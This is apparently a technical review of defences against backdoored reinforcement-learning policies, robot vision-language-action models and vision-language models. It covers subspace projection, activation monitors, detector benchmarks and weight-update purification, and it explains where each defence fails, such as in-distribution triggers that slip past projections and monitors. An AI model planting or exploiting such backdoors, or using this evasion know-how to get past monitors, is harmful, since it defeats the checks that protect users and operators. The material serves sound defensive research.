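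| d | Discarded clean variance | Trigger length that survives | Eigengap | Loss term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 0 | 5 | 27.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0 | 3 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | none | 0 |

The best choice here is d = 3, which removes the whole trigger and discards only 3.4% of the clean variance. Raising d to 4 recovers most of that 3.4% but lets through 60% of the trigger's length.

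The length of the part of the trigger that survives is only a rough guide to the harm. With L = 0.1, the full trigger can move at most 30 percentage points of probability from one action to another, and the surviving part, with length 3.6, can move at most 18. A backdoor that responds only to the complete trigger might not be activated by the surviving part, but a small shift at every step can add up over an episode.

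### What the bound tells the downloader

At d = 3, the theorem limits the loss to 7.7 plus the estimation error. If the optimal policy has a value of 10, the theorem guarantees that the sanitised policy has a value of at least about 2.3, minus that error. At d = 2, the loss term exceeds the maximum value, so even a policy with zero value would satisfy the guarantee.

The policy could still play well at d = 2, because projecting away the last three axes does no harm if the policy ignores them. The bound covers the worst policy that L allows, and it is also twice as large as it needs to be. The proof multiplies the total change in the action probabilities by the highest possible future reward, but half the total change is enough, because the other actions lose whatever probability one action gains. With that correction, the loss term falls to 3.9 at d = 3 and 8.1 at d = 2.

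A downloader might prefer to choose d based on the loss he can accept. To keep the loss term below 1, a tenth of the maximum value, he can discard a variance of at most 0.01, or 0.04 with the correction. Even d = 4 discards 0.1, so only d = 5 meets his target, but it provides no defence.

The loss term can only fall as d rises, so it always favours a larger d. The theorem still holds at d = 5, but only because it assumes that the trigger lies entirely in the complement, which is empty at d = 5 and so cannot contain a trigger. At d = 4 the example breaks this assumption, so the 3.2 in the table is not a guarantee against this trigger.

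By the same reasoning as for the loss term, whatever part of the trigger survives can do harm of at most L/(1 − γ)² times its length. In the example, this bound is 10 per unit of length, which comes to 36 at d = 4 and 60 at d = 5. Adding the bound to the loss term gives 27.6, 16.1, 7.7, 39.2 and 60 for the five values of d, and the smallest total is at d = 3. But the downloader cannot calculate these totals without knowing the trigger.

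He is unlikely to know L either. He can query the policy on pairs of similar states to show that L is at least a certain size, but he cannot rule out a larger L, because the policy may change more abruptly between states he has not tested. The bound is therefore most useful for comparing how much clean information could be lost at different values of d. Since the loss term depends on the square root of r, he has to cut the discarded variance to a quarter to halve that term.

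### Why the downloader sees only one side

The downloader can compute the eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the discarded variance from clean observations. He can also measure the sanitised policy's clean return by running it in his trusted environment. None of these figures depends on the trigger. If he moves from d = 3 to d = 4 in the example, the discarded variance and the loss term both fall, and the clean return probably stays the same or rises. However, 3.6 units of the trigger now reach the policy, and he can't detect this from anything he can measure.

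Choosing k for SPECTRE is easier, because the training data contain the poison and the trainer can compute a score that tends to rise when the filter removes the poison.

The downloader can invent triggers, such as a bright square in one corner of the picture, and calculate exactly how much of each one survives, but this covers only the triggers he thinks of. If he knows nothing about a trigger, he can treat it as a vector pointing in a random direction, which keeps d/D of its squared length on average. In the example with d = 3, that is 60%.

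The same average shows how much the defence depends on where the trigger lies. Uddin and colleagues kept 20 of the 160 dimensions in their mobile-network data, so a trigger in a random direction would retain an eighth of its squared length. In Breakout, Bharti and colleagues kept about 20,000 of 28,224 dimensions, so such a trigger would retain about 71% of its squared length, or 84% of its length. Their projection would have done little against a trigger spread at random over the picture.

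### Why low variance does not mean low importance

The effect on clean performance is easier to measure, but discarded variance is a poor proxy for it because variance measures how much a coordinate changes, not how the policy uses it.

Suppose the fifth axis in the example is the output of a pedestrian sensor in a self-driving car. It reads 5 when someone steps into the road, which happens in one state out of 250, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is about 0.1, the smallest of the five, so every projection with d below 5 removes it. If nobody walks across the test track, the clean return will not show the loss. The trigger adds 4.8 on this same axis, so no choice of d can keep the pedestrian signal and block that part of the trigger.

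Breakout has a similar problem. In a simplified version of the game, the ball occupies one pixel and is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 positions. Each brick covers 20 pixels and is present half the time, and every lit pixel has the value 1. The pixels of a brick appear and disappear together, so each brick varies along a single direction, with a variance of 20 × ¼ = 5. The ball's variance is split evenly over 999 directions, with only 0.001 in each.

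A projection that ranks directions by variance therefore keeps every brick before any part of the ball, although the player needs the ball's position to know where to move the paddle. With 100 bricks that vary independently, the ball accounts for about 0.2% of the variance, so a projection that keeps 99% of the variance could erase the ball. The downloader has to keep nearly all of the ball's 999 directions to show it clearly, which may be one reason the real game needs so many dimensions.

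Variance also depends on the units. Recording the example's fifth coordinate in millimetres instead of centimetres raises its variance from 0.1 to 10, equal to the largest. The projection would then keep that axis even at small values of d, and with it the larger part of the trigger. Uddin and colleagues avoid arbitrary units by rescaling each coordinate to a variance of 1 before computing the subspace. But this is also a choice, because it gives every coordinate equal weight.

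### Rules for choosing d

These are the results of several simple rules in the five-dimensional example:

| Rule | d | Discarded clean variance | Trigger length that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues | 1 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Largest ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues | 4 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Keep at least 80% of the variance | 2 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Keep at least 95% of the variance | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
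| Keep at least 99% of the variance | 4 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Keep every eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 | 0 | 6 |

Choosing d at the largest gap between eigenvalues makes the subspace easy to estimate. The theorem requires a number of clean samples proportional to d divided by the square of the gap, so for the same estimation error, d = 3 needs 33 times as many samples as d = 1, and d = 4 needs 625 times as many. But the rule doesn't account for how much clean information it discards. It also tends to pick small values of d, because large eigenvalues are usually further apart. In the example, it discards 43% of the variance to remove a trigger that d = 3 would also have removed.

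Uddin and colleagues define d by the largest gap between singular values, which also gives d = 1 in the example. In their main experiments they use d = 20 without saying whether the rule produced that number. They also tried values from 4 to 80, and the return under attack was stable from about 10 upwards. This supports a lower limit on d but is weak evidence about an upper one, because they built the triggers to lie in the complement of the safe subspace. If they rebuilt the triggers for each value of d, the projection would have removed them every time.

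**The largest ratio** between consecutive eigenvalues marks the sharpest drop on a logarithmic plot. In the example, the ratios are 2, 2.5, 4 and 5, so the rule stops after the fourth eigenvalue. Bharti and colleagues also used a logarithmic plot, but looked for the first major drop. Their cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ in practice keeps every direction in which the clean observations varied at all.

Such a low cut-off makes the approximation error small. In Breakout it discards about 8,200 directions, so if their true eigenvalues are all below 10⁻¹⁰, the discarded variance is less than a millionth. With L = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss term is then below 0.1, compared with a maximum value of 100. But the projection then removes only what clean data never contain. In the example, all five eigenvalues are well above the cut-off, so it removes nothing.

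The drop can also mislead a downloader who has too few samples. With 4,000 samples, the eigenvalues on a logarithmic plot drop sharply after the 4,000th at the latest, even if the clean data vary in 20,000 directions. The downloader can check for this by collecting twice as many samples. If the drop moves, its position reflects the number of samples.

Keeping **a fixed share of the variance** directly limits how much is discarded, but the percentage is arbitrary. In the example, 95% happens to give the best answer, while 99% lets most of the trigger through. A downloader who raises the percentage to protect the policy's clean performance weakens the defence without noticing.

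In **a sweep of clean performance**, the downloader runs the sanitised policy in the trusted environment at several values of d and keeps the smallest one with an acceptable return. This avoids using variance as a stand-in for importance. The smallest value is sensible because each larger subspace contains the previous one, so raising d can never shorten the surviving part of the trigger. If the policy in the example needs only the first three axes, the sweep gives d = 3. If it also needs the fourth, the sweep gives d = 4, and the downloader cannot tell that this value is unsafe.

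This rule has the best justification of the four, but it is slow. Yu and colleagues report an average clean return of 445 in Breakout with a spread of 125. If that spread is the standard deviation between episodes, the downloader needs about 250 episodes at each value of d to detect a 5% drop with reasonable confidence. At the speed they measured for the projected policy, testing 20 values would take more than six hours. The sweep also tests only situations that come up in the trusted environment, so it would miss the pedestrian.

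The downloader should measure the clean return himself, because two tests of the projection in Breakout gave very different results. Yu and colleagues found that the clean return fell by 52%. Chen and colleagues used 12,000 clean steps, and the score fell from 22.93 to 21.46, or about 6%. In Pong, their score fell from 1.000 to 0.973.

With 12,000 observations, Chen and colleagues cannot have kept more than 12,000 useful dimensions, far fewer than Bharti and colleagues did. But their task was easier. They stopped each Breakout game after 550 steps, when fewer bricks have gone and the screens vary less, and they stopped Pong at the first point. They also report identical scores with and without the trigger, both for the projection and for BIRD, which retrains the policy. The projection's scores would match if it removed the trigger completely and both tests used the same random seeds, but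 that would not explain the match for BIRD, so Chen and colleagues may have reused a single measurement.

Yu and colleagues do not give d in their main text, so the two results are hard to compare.

### The Breakout sweeps

Bharti and colleagues varied d in both of their games and measured the sanitised policy's return under attack. In Boxing they used 40 clean samples, and the singular values dropped sharply after the 24th of 32 dimensions, as you would expect if two of the eight bytes from each time step never change.

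The Breakout experiment used 32,768 clean samples. The first major drop came near 20,000 of the 28,224 dimensions. In both games, the return under attack fell when d was well below or well above the drop.

The two failures in Breakout have different causes. Below 20,000 dimensions, the projection removes details that appear in clean play, probably including much of the ball. Above 20,000, the extra eigenvectors have eigenvalues of practically zero, so the clean data do not determine their directions. If those directions are arbitrary within the complement, keeping some of them restores a proportional share of the trigger's squared length. At d = 25,000, for example, the projection would keep about 5,000 of the 8,200 spare directions, and therefore about 61% of the trigger's squared length, or 78% of its length.

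Bharti and colleagues could run this sweep because they had planted the backdoor and knew the trigger. Someone who downloads the network must choose d from the singular values alone. That worked in these two games, where the first major drop matched a value of d that did well under attack. But both triggers lay in directions where clean observations hardly change, so stopping at that drop was bound to work. The same rule fails in the five-dimensional example, where the trigger lies in directions with low but real variance.

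Vyas and colleagues present a similar sweep for Breakout, also with 32,768 samples. For the white square, they too find that keeping 20,000 dimensions blocks the trigger and preserves the policy's performance, though this curve may also come from the original experiments.

They nevertheless conclude that changing the number of dimensions made no substantial difference to the agent's performance. In context, this refers to a second trigger, a tile missing from the brick wall, which the projection failed to neutralise at any d they tested. Clean screens often have gaps in the wall, so this trigger lies mostly in directions that the safe subspace keeps.

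In the five-dimensional example, the equivalent is a trigger of length 6 along the first axis. Raising d restores the clean observations that a small d damages, but the projection keeps the whole trigger at every d from 1 to 5, so the return under attack can stay low throughout the sweep.

Vyas and colleagues saw a slight improvement beyond 25,000 dimensions, with no sign of further gains at 28,000, the largest value they tested. The improvement may be noise. Better observations are unlikely to explain it, because the directions added after 20,000 contain almost no clean variation.

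## What happens when the trigger resembles ordinary data?

Safe-subspace sanitisation protects a policy only from the part of a trigger that lies outside the safe subspace. Any trigger f is the sum of a part inside the subspace, f₁, and a part in the complement, f₂. Because the projection P is linear,

P(s + f) = Ps + Pf₁ + Pf₂ = Ps + f₁

The projection removes f₂ and passes f₁ to the policy unchanged. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the trigger (4, 0) is the sum of (2, 2), which lies in the safe subspace, and (2, −2), which lies in the complement. Adding the trigger to the centred observation (3, 3) gives (7, 3), which projects to (5, 5) instead of (3, 3).

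Collecting more clean data does not help, because it only improves the estimate of P. A different subspace may not help either. Suppose the trigger turns one clean observation, s, into another clean observation, s′, so that f = s′ − s. A projection that removes f maps s and s′ to the same point, so the policy receives the same input in both situations. If it should act differently in them, the downloader has to give up either clean performance or protection.

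### In-distribution triggers

An in-distribution trigger resembles the data the agent normally sees, but depends on conditions that almost never arise unless the attacker arranges them. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, proposed such triggers for policies and suspected that they would be harder to detect. Vyas and colleagues, for example, used a missing brick in Breakout. A gap in the wall looks ordinary, but in practice the rules of the game prevent this particular one.

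The backdoor triggered by the gap was planted in the same way as the one triggered by the white square. Sanitisation removed the square from the screen but left the gap. Collecting more clean samples helped no more against the gap than changing the number of dimensions did.

The safe subspace contains a screen that never occurs in clean play because a subspace that can represent each brick as present or absent can also represent every combination of bricks, including the impossible ones. The covariance matrix records only how pairs of pixels vary together, and this is not enough to determine which complete walls of bricks can occur. Clean screens therefore fill only a small part of the subspace they span, and an attacker can use the rest.

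The theorem of Bharti and colleagues assumes that the trigger lies in the complement, so this result does not contradict it, but the result does show that the assumption excludes some realistic attacks. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) saw a similar failure in Q*bert, another Atari game, where a large trace of the trigger remained on the screen after sanitisation.

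### A test that the projection could hardly fail

Uddin and colleagues studied mobile-network policies of a kind that an operator may buy ready-made from an outside vendor. The 160 numbers in each observation are eight measurements, such as bitrates, error rates and signal strength, for each of the last 20 time steps. The policy chooses between two actions, one that maintains the quality of service and one that degrades it.

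The experiments used four published backdoor attacks. TrojDRL and BadRL tamper with observations and rewards while the policy gathers experience, while SleeperNets and Q-Incept tamper with the stored record of that experience. In the main test, the triggers lowered the average return from about 0.17 to between −3.8 and −4.7. Projection onto 20 dimensions restored all of the lost return for each attack.

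The projection also provides an alarm, because a trigger in the complement increases the residual. The alarm's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered observation has a larger residual than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Even an alarm this good could be a nuisance in use, because its threshold is set so that 1% of clean observations exceed it. Controllers of this kind act every 10 milliseconds to one second, so the operator could expect a false alarm every second on average at the fastest rate and every 100 seconds at the slowest.

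The full recovery is less impressive than it looks, because of how they built the triggers. They started with a change Δ that makes the network measurements look worse, and added only the part of Δ that lies in the complement, (I − P)Δ. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so

P(I − P)Δ = PΔ − PΔ = 0

The projection therefore removes every trigger of this form, regardless of Δ or how the attacker planted the backdoor, so testing four attacks instead of one adds little.

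The experiment is also a weak test of whether the policy can still act well when it sees only 20 of the 160 dimensions. Maintaining the quality of service is always the right choice in this task, so a policy that ignored its input and always made that choice would get the best possible return. The projection could therefore discard nearly everything useful without lowering the return.

Another of their experiments strengthens this suspicion. They computed a second subspace from data in which 10% of the observations were poisoned. On average, it lay about 79 degrees from the clean subspace, further than the roughly 70 degrees expected between two random subspaces of that size. Projecting onto it still restored the full return. Perhaps almost any projection makes these policies fall back on the right action.

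### The complement share

In a more informative experiment, Uddin and colleagues added all of Δ, including the part inside the safe subspace. They measured each trigger's complement share, the length of its part in the complement divided by its full length.

| Attack | Complement share | Trigger length that survives | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% |
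| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% |

The third column follows approximately from Pythagoras' theorem, because the two parts of a trigger are perpendicular. The complement share is easy to misread as the fraction of the trigger that projection removes. With a share of 67%, nearly three quarters of the trigger's length remains after projection. Uddin and colleagues call the share an "energy fraction", but that term usually refers to squared lengths, and by that measure the share would be about 45%.

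Recovery falls as the complement share falls, as expected from linearity. Four data points cannot establish the paper's further claim that the share is the sole predictor of recovery. BadRL's trigger also did the least damage before any defence, lowering the return to −2.2 compared with −4.6 or below for the others. The recovery figures may not be very stable, since another table in the paper gives 7.5% for SleeperNets. No trigger had a share between 67% and 98%, so the experiment does not show where in that range the protection fails.

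The residual alarm failed along with the projection. For the three attacks with the lower shares, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.62. The part of the trigger inside the safe subspace has no effect on the residual, so the alarm cannot detect what the projection lets through. Some triggered observations had smaller residuals than clean ones, because the trigger reduced the ordinary variation in the complement.

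A nonlinear filter can do better because it can learn which combinations of values occur together. Uddin and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on clean observations only. Feeding its reconstructions to the policy recovered between 94.7% and 100% of the lost return for all four attacks. This is promising, but the autoencoder, like the projection, had the advantage that one action was always right. The team also trained a classifier that separated clean from triggered observations perfectly, but it learned from labelled examples of both, and someone who downloads a policy has no triggered examples.

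### Are eight clean samples enough?

Uddin and colleagues report full recovery with a clean sample of only eight, but they describe the sample as eight states in one place and eight episodes in another. Eight states span at most seven dimensions once the mean is subtracted, so they cannot determine the 20-dimensional subspace the experiment was supposed to use. Eight episodes of 50 steps, the length used in their evaluation, would provide up to 400 states. That could be enough to find 20 directions, although neighbouring states share 19 of their 20 time steps, so each adds little new information.

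On either reading, the experiment could not have revealed a shortage of clean data, because it used only triggers from the complement and the task does not penalise a policy for losing clean information. In Boxing, by contrast, the policy played worse when the sample of clean data was too small.

### Reading the policy's activations

Even when a triggered observation looks ordinary, the policy must process it differently from the same scene without the trigger, or it would take its usual action. Vyas and colleagues therefore proposed monitoring the policy's hidden activations instead of altering the observations. This requires access to the network's internals.

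They tested the idea in a small grid world that Ashcraft and Karra designed. The agent has to cross a river of lava through a gap to reach a goal. Three other lava squares change position from episode to episode. When they line up with the river to form a cross, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. Without this trigger, the backdoored agent and a clean one both succeeded in about 95% of episodes.

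They recorded the activations of the 256 neurons in the network that chooses the actions, over 1,000 episodes where the agent could see the goal and 1,000 where it could see the cross. They compared the two groups with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be larger than in the other. Some neurons' activations differed significantly at the 5% level.

This is weak evidence by itself. With 256 neurons, about 13 would pass such a test by chance even if none responded to the trigger. Each group also had more than 3,000 observations, enough to make very small differences significant, and observations from one episode are not independent. Above all, a cross of lava looks different from a goal, so even a clean agent's neurons would probably respond differently to the two. Showing the cross to the clean agent as well would help separate the effect of the backdoor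 from that of the picture.

They next built classifiers, which are a more direct test. They used 10,000 clean episodes to find the normal range of each neuron's activation. A classifier counts the activations outside these ranges and flags the episode if the count exceeds a threshold. The best version, whose ranges covered the middle 96% of clean activations, flagged 92% of triggered episodes and 3% of clean ones.

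That version was the best of 720 (nine sets of ranges with 80 thresholds each), which they compared using triggered episodes. This selection probably did not inflate the result much, because most of the nine sets had an AUROC above 0.95, and a downloader could use clean episodes alone to choose a threshold that gives 3% false alarms. A greater limitation is that they tested only one trigger in one small environment. They also give the number of neurons the classifiers used as 64 in one place and 256 in another.

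### What to do after an alarm

A projection always gives the policy an observation to act on. A detector only warns that the next action may be unsafe, so the downloader needs another way to choose an action. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a human, such as the driver of a car, but the human may have little time to react. In the grid world, the cross was in view for only about three observations per episode. Their results are for whole episodes, so they do not show whether the alarm would come before the agent stepped into the lava.

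False alarms are also a problem. If one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger, a detector with these error rates raises about 30 false alarms for every real one. A driver who has to take over that often for no reason may become inattentive.

Yu and colleagues criticise the activation classifier because it detects backdoors but doesn't counter them. Their own defence also overrides the policy's actions automatically. Before deployment, they record the most common action at each time step of clean play. If the policy's action probabilities look abnormal for five steps in a row, the defence switches to the recorded action half of the time. In Breakout, this raised the average return under attack to 518, which is more than the undefended policy scored without a trigger.

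The recorded action depends on the time step, not on what the agent sees. This can work in a game that unfolds much the same way each time, but the most common action 400 steps into previous drives would be a poor guide for a car. Waiting for five abnormal steps is also risky, because a single triggered action can do permanent harm.

A detector that checks each step separately can react sooner. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) describes one that uses only states and actions. It fits a statistical model to 20,000 clean episodes and flags steps where the model is unusually uncertain. Against a recent attack on Pong and Breakout, it caught 75% to 80% of the triggered steps and wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean ones. In a clean episode of 200 steps, that would mean about 20 false alarms, so the fallback would have to be nearly as good as the policy itself.

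Their detector worked about as well on backdoors that run as a separate program beside the policy. This is an advantage over reading activations, because an activation monitor attached only to the main network could miss such backdoors. But their single-player tests used patches of random pixels as triggers, so those tests do not show how the detector would handle a missing brick.

### Detectors for robots

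The most extensive recent tests of activation monitoring are on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) monitors how activations in different layers and parts of the image change as the model processes an observation, and sets its alarm threshold from clean runs. In simulated household tasks, it caught 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs for one attack and all 2,000 for another. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack.

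They also have a more flexible fallback than a fixed list of actions. After an alarm, the defence searches for a small region of the image that, when covered, returns the activations to normal. It then fills in that region from its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the model. Across the two attacks, this raised the success rate on triggered runs from 0% to between 84% and 98%. With a real robot arm, success rose from 1 run in 30 to 15 in one task and 24 in the other. Without a trigger, the same model succeeded in 17 and 28 runs.

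Removing the trigger works when it is a patch or a foreign object. If the trigger cannot be separated from the objects the robot needs, removing it would remove part of the task, so the defence is meant to stop safely instead. Fu and colleagues do not claim to recover from such triggers, which are the closest counterpart here to the missing brick.

*TMT* (2026) tests this detector, nine others and a new one of its own on two further attacks. In GoBA, a physical object in the scene redirects the robot to a different goal through movements that each look normal. In DropVLA, a red dot together with the word "carefully" makes the robot open its gripper. In one setting, the researchers fitted each detector to clean runs from only three of ten tasks and tested it on the other seven. In the other, they fitted it to clean runs from all the tested tasks. The table shows the share of triggered runs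 each detector caught, with its false alarm rate in brackets.

| Detector | GoBA, new tasks | GoBA, familiar tasks | DropVLA, new tasks | DropVLA, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 18.0% (50.9%) | 18.6% (22.2%) | 0.4% (0.4%) | 10.0% (21.9%) |
| DUP-MS | 4.9% (0.0%) | 99.2% (62.8%) | 1.6% (2.0%) | 69.4% (61.9%) |
| FIPER | 5.1% (1.1%) | 69.6% (3.8%) | 26.0% (0.0%) | 100% (6.9%) |
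| *TMT* | 83.4% (8.6%) | 95.4% (0.6%) | 73.6% (0.0%) | 100% (1.3%) |

DUP-MS, adapted from a defence for language models, measures distances between activations after a form of whitening and combines them with spectral statistics. FIPER predicts when a robot is about to fail. Both caught far more triggered runs on familiar tasks, although DUP-MS also flagged most of the clean ones. A detector fitted to clean runs learns what is normal for those runs, but a new task changes the activations, as a trigger does. A detector fitted on a test track would have the same problem.

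Fu and colleagues' detector did badly even on familiar tasks, so unfamiliar surroundings cannot be the main reason. In the same comparison, it caught every run triggered by a white patch, the kind of attack they had studied. Its failure on GoBA and DropVLA suggests that different backdoors leave different traces in the activations, and a monitor built for one kind of backdoor can miss another.

The results for *TMT*'s own detector need some caution, because *TMT* ran the comparison itself and describes it as post hoc. The detector has two parts. The first checks the representations that enter the model's main network and needs only clean runs. The second checks how activations change between two neighbouring layers, which are chosen after the first part has caught an attack on a familiar task. On DropVLA with new tasks, the first part alone caught 15.2% of the triggered runs. The detector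 could reach the 73.6% in the table only after the downloader's robot had been attacked on a familiar task.

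## Can projection remove a backdoor from neurons or weights?

Safe-subspace sanitisation and activation monitors leave the backdoor in the network, so any trigger they miss still works. A downloader with access to the network's internals may try to remove the backdoor itself. He can again use SVD, this time to find the few directions the backdoor uses, then remove those and keep the rest.

### Three ways to edit a network

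The simplest edit is to silence neurons. If h is the representation at some layer, the downloader picks the neurons he suspects and sets their activations to zero:

h′ᵢ = 0 if he suspects neuron i, and h′ᵢ = hᵢ otherwise

He can also project activations. He makes k suspicious directions (perpendicular unit vectors) the columns of a matrix V and subtracts the part of h that lies along them:

h′ = h − λVVᵀh

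With λ = 1 this removes that part completely, and a smaller λ only weakens it.

Projecting weight updates changes the weights instead of the activations. It applies when someone has fine-tuned a public network, meaning that they continued its training on new data. Let M₀ be one of the public network's weight matrices, M the same matrix after fine-tuning, and U = M − M₀ the update. If the columns of D are the suspicious directions, the downloader replaces M with

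M′ = M₀ + U(I − DDᵀ)

For an input x to that layer, M′x equals M₀x + U(x − DDᵀx). The public weights M₀ still act on all of x, but the fine-tuning update U now acts on x with its component along the suspicious directions removed.

Suppose a trigger raises two neurons by 3 each, turning the clean activations (2, −2) into (5, 1). Silencing the first neuron gives (0, 1) and silencing both gives (0, 0), so neither recovers the original. Projecting out the direction (1, 1) gives (2, −2). The same projection would also turn a clean (3, 3) into (0, 0), so the downloader needs a direction that the trigger uses but clean inputs mostly do not.

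Projecting activations adds a step to every use of the network and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who copies the network without the extra step gets a working backdoor. Silencing neurons permanently or projecting weights adds no computation at run time.

### Finding suspicious neurons

The ideal measure of a neuron's part in a backdoor is its trigger-activated change, the average over clean inputs x of

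hᵢ(x + f) − hᵢ(x)

where f is the trigger. Silencing the neurons with the largest changes can remove a backdoor at little cost to accuracy, according to Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. But a defender can compute the changes only if he has inputs with the trigger.

Pruning methods, which silence neurons permanently, therefore use substitutes. Fine-Pruning picks neurons that are inactive on clean data. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) picks neurons that are sensitive to adversarial noise, and Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) picks those with large weights. Iwahana and colleagues say these substitutes often match the true changes poorly. Their own method uses clean data to find the smallest shift that would move every clean representation into a given class. This shift is unusually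 short for the target label, and they fine-tune the network to classify correctly despite it.

In *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*, Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the defender already has triggered samples. They subtract the mean final-layer activations of clean images from the activations of triggered images, then apply SVD to the differences. Each entry of the top right singular vector corresponds to one neuron, so the large entries identify neurons that tend to change together.

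The experiments used six image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with backdoors that responded to between two and eight different triggers. The AUROC for telling triggered pictures from clean ones was 0.985 with two triggers and 0.942 with eight. The results include no AUROC for neurons. The defence projects the activations, with k = 18 and λ = 0.78, and does not silence any neurons.

To choose k, they estimate how many directions the differences effectively occupy. If the singular values are σᵢ, the estimate is

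(Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

which equals m when m singular values are the same and the rest are zero. The table shows what other values of k would have done to a network with four triggers.

| k | Share of squared differences covered | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 94.2% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 94.1% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 62.2% | 94.0% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 78.1% | 92.0% | 1.2% |
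| 100 | 86.5% | 57.0% | 1.2% |

Projecting out one direction left half of the attacks working. Projecting out more than 18 stopped no more attacks and began to destroy features the network needs. This is not surprising, because the differences also contain ordinary variation between pictures, since each is measured between a triggered picture and the average clean picture, not the same picture without the trigger.

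Across all the networks, the attack success rate fell from 94.2–99.8% to an average of 2.1%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, but by about 4 points for the smaller of two vision transformers. The target class makes up only a tenth of the test pictures, so its accuracy could fall sharply even when the average loss is small.

The projection did slightly better than a method that combines retraining with ANP, which silences neurons. On the four convolutional networks, the projection left average attack success rates of 1.3% to 2.6%, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the other method. Both methods had the same triggered samples. The projection's clearer advantage is that it needs no retraining.

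In practice, a defender seldom has triggered samples, and Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that assuming access to them is close to assuming an oracle. In one test they computed the directions from four types of trigger and applied them to four others. The attack success rate was 2.1% for the new triggers and 0.9% for the known ones. But the defender still had triggered samples from the same network, and all the triggers led to the same target label. Two of the eight types also use the same corner patch at inference, so one of the "new" triggers may have matched a known one.

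Some of the accuracy figures are hard to explain. With four triggers and 5% of the training set poisoned per trigger, the same type of network has a clean accuracy of 94.0% on the validation pictures and 98.4% on the test set. Its average accuracy before the defence was 99.1%, far above the 92–93% that Tran and colleagues reached with a similar network, even though in the most extreme setting eight triggers each poisoned 10% of the training set, or 80% in total.

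Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested a related defence a month earlier in *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering*. It also filters the input pictures, but is meant to project only the suspicious ones. Yet all 126 clean-accuracy figures for two to eight triggers are identical in the two papers, to two decimal places. Separate measurements of two different defences would be unlikely to agree so exactly. The same group wrote both papers, so the earlier one would not be independent confirmation in any case.

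### Comparing weight updates by their angles

A defender without triggered samples can compare the suspect network with a clean one. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, do this for models that generate text from an image and a text prompt. People often adapt such a model by fine-tuning only its connector, the small component that passes image features to the language model. An outside service that does this fine-tuning can plant a backdoor.

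The method compares subspaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any line in one and any line in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between lines perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspaces. A floor and a wall share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°. If the columns of V₁ and the columns of V₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of V₁ᵀV₂ are the cosines of the principal angles. The singular value decomposition (SVD) of V₁ᵀV₂ also gives the lines.

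The downloader has the public weights, the suspect weights and a few clean samples. For each weight matrix in the connector, he does the following:

1. Subtract the public weights from the suspect ones and find the top ten right singular vectors of this update.
2. Fine-tune the public weights on 64 clean samples for eight gradient steps (small adjustments of the weights), and find the top ten right singular vectors of that update.
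3. Compute the principal angles between the two subspaces.
4. Take the directions in the suspect subspace with angles above 50° and project them out of the suspect update.

Yang and colleagues call the result pseudo-benign because eight steps are far too few to train a good model. But the downloader needs only the directions of the model's update, which settle early because successive steps on similar data push the weights in similar directions. After two steps, the suspicious directions found this way had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model.

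Most angles between the top five directions of backdoored and clean updates were below 30°, but in each of six attacks one was above 70°. The singular values were nearly the same with and without the backdoor, so a defender who looked only for unusually strong directions, as the spectral signature filter does, would have found nothing.

They tested the six attacks on two models, each with a captioning task and a question-answering task. The attack success rate fell to 0% in all 24 cases, though with 512 test pictures per case, a true rate of up to about 0.6% could still produce that result. The table gives the figures for one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely captions match those written by people.

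| Attack | Captions: attack success before | Clean score before | Clean score after | Questions: attack success before | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.4% | 121.5 | 125.9 | 92.3% | 76.9% | 77.5% |
| Blended | 97.9% | 130.0 | 131.8 | 98.8% | 67.8% | 65.5% |
| WaNet | 98.6% | 121.5 | 126.2 | 95.7% | 76.1% | 79.7% |
| ISSBA | 98.4% | 126.7 | 125.1 | 99.2% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
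| TrojVLM | 100% | 107.7 | 130.1 | 99.8% | 75.4% | 76.7% |
| VLOOD | 81.6% | 117.4 | 121.8 | 99.4% | 70.2% | 61.4% |

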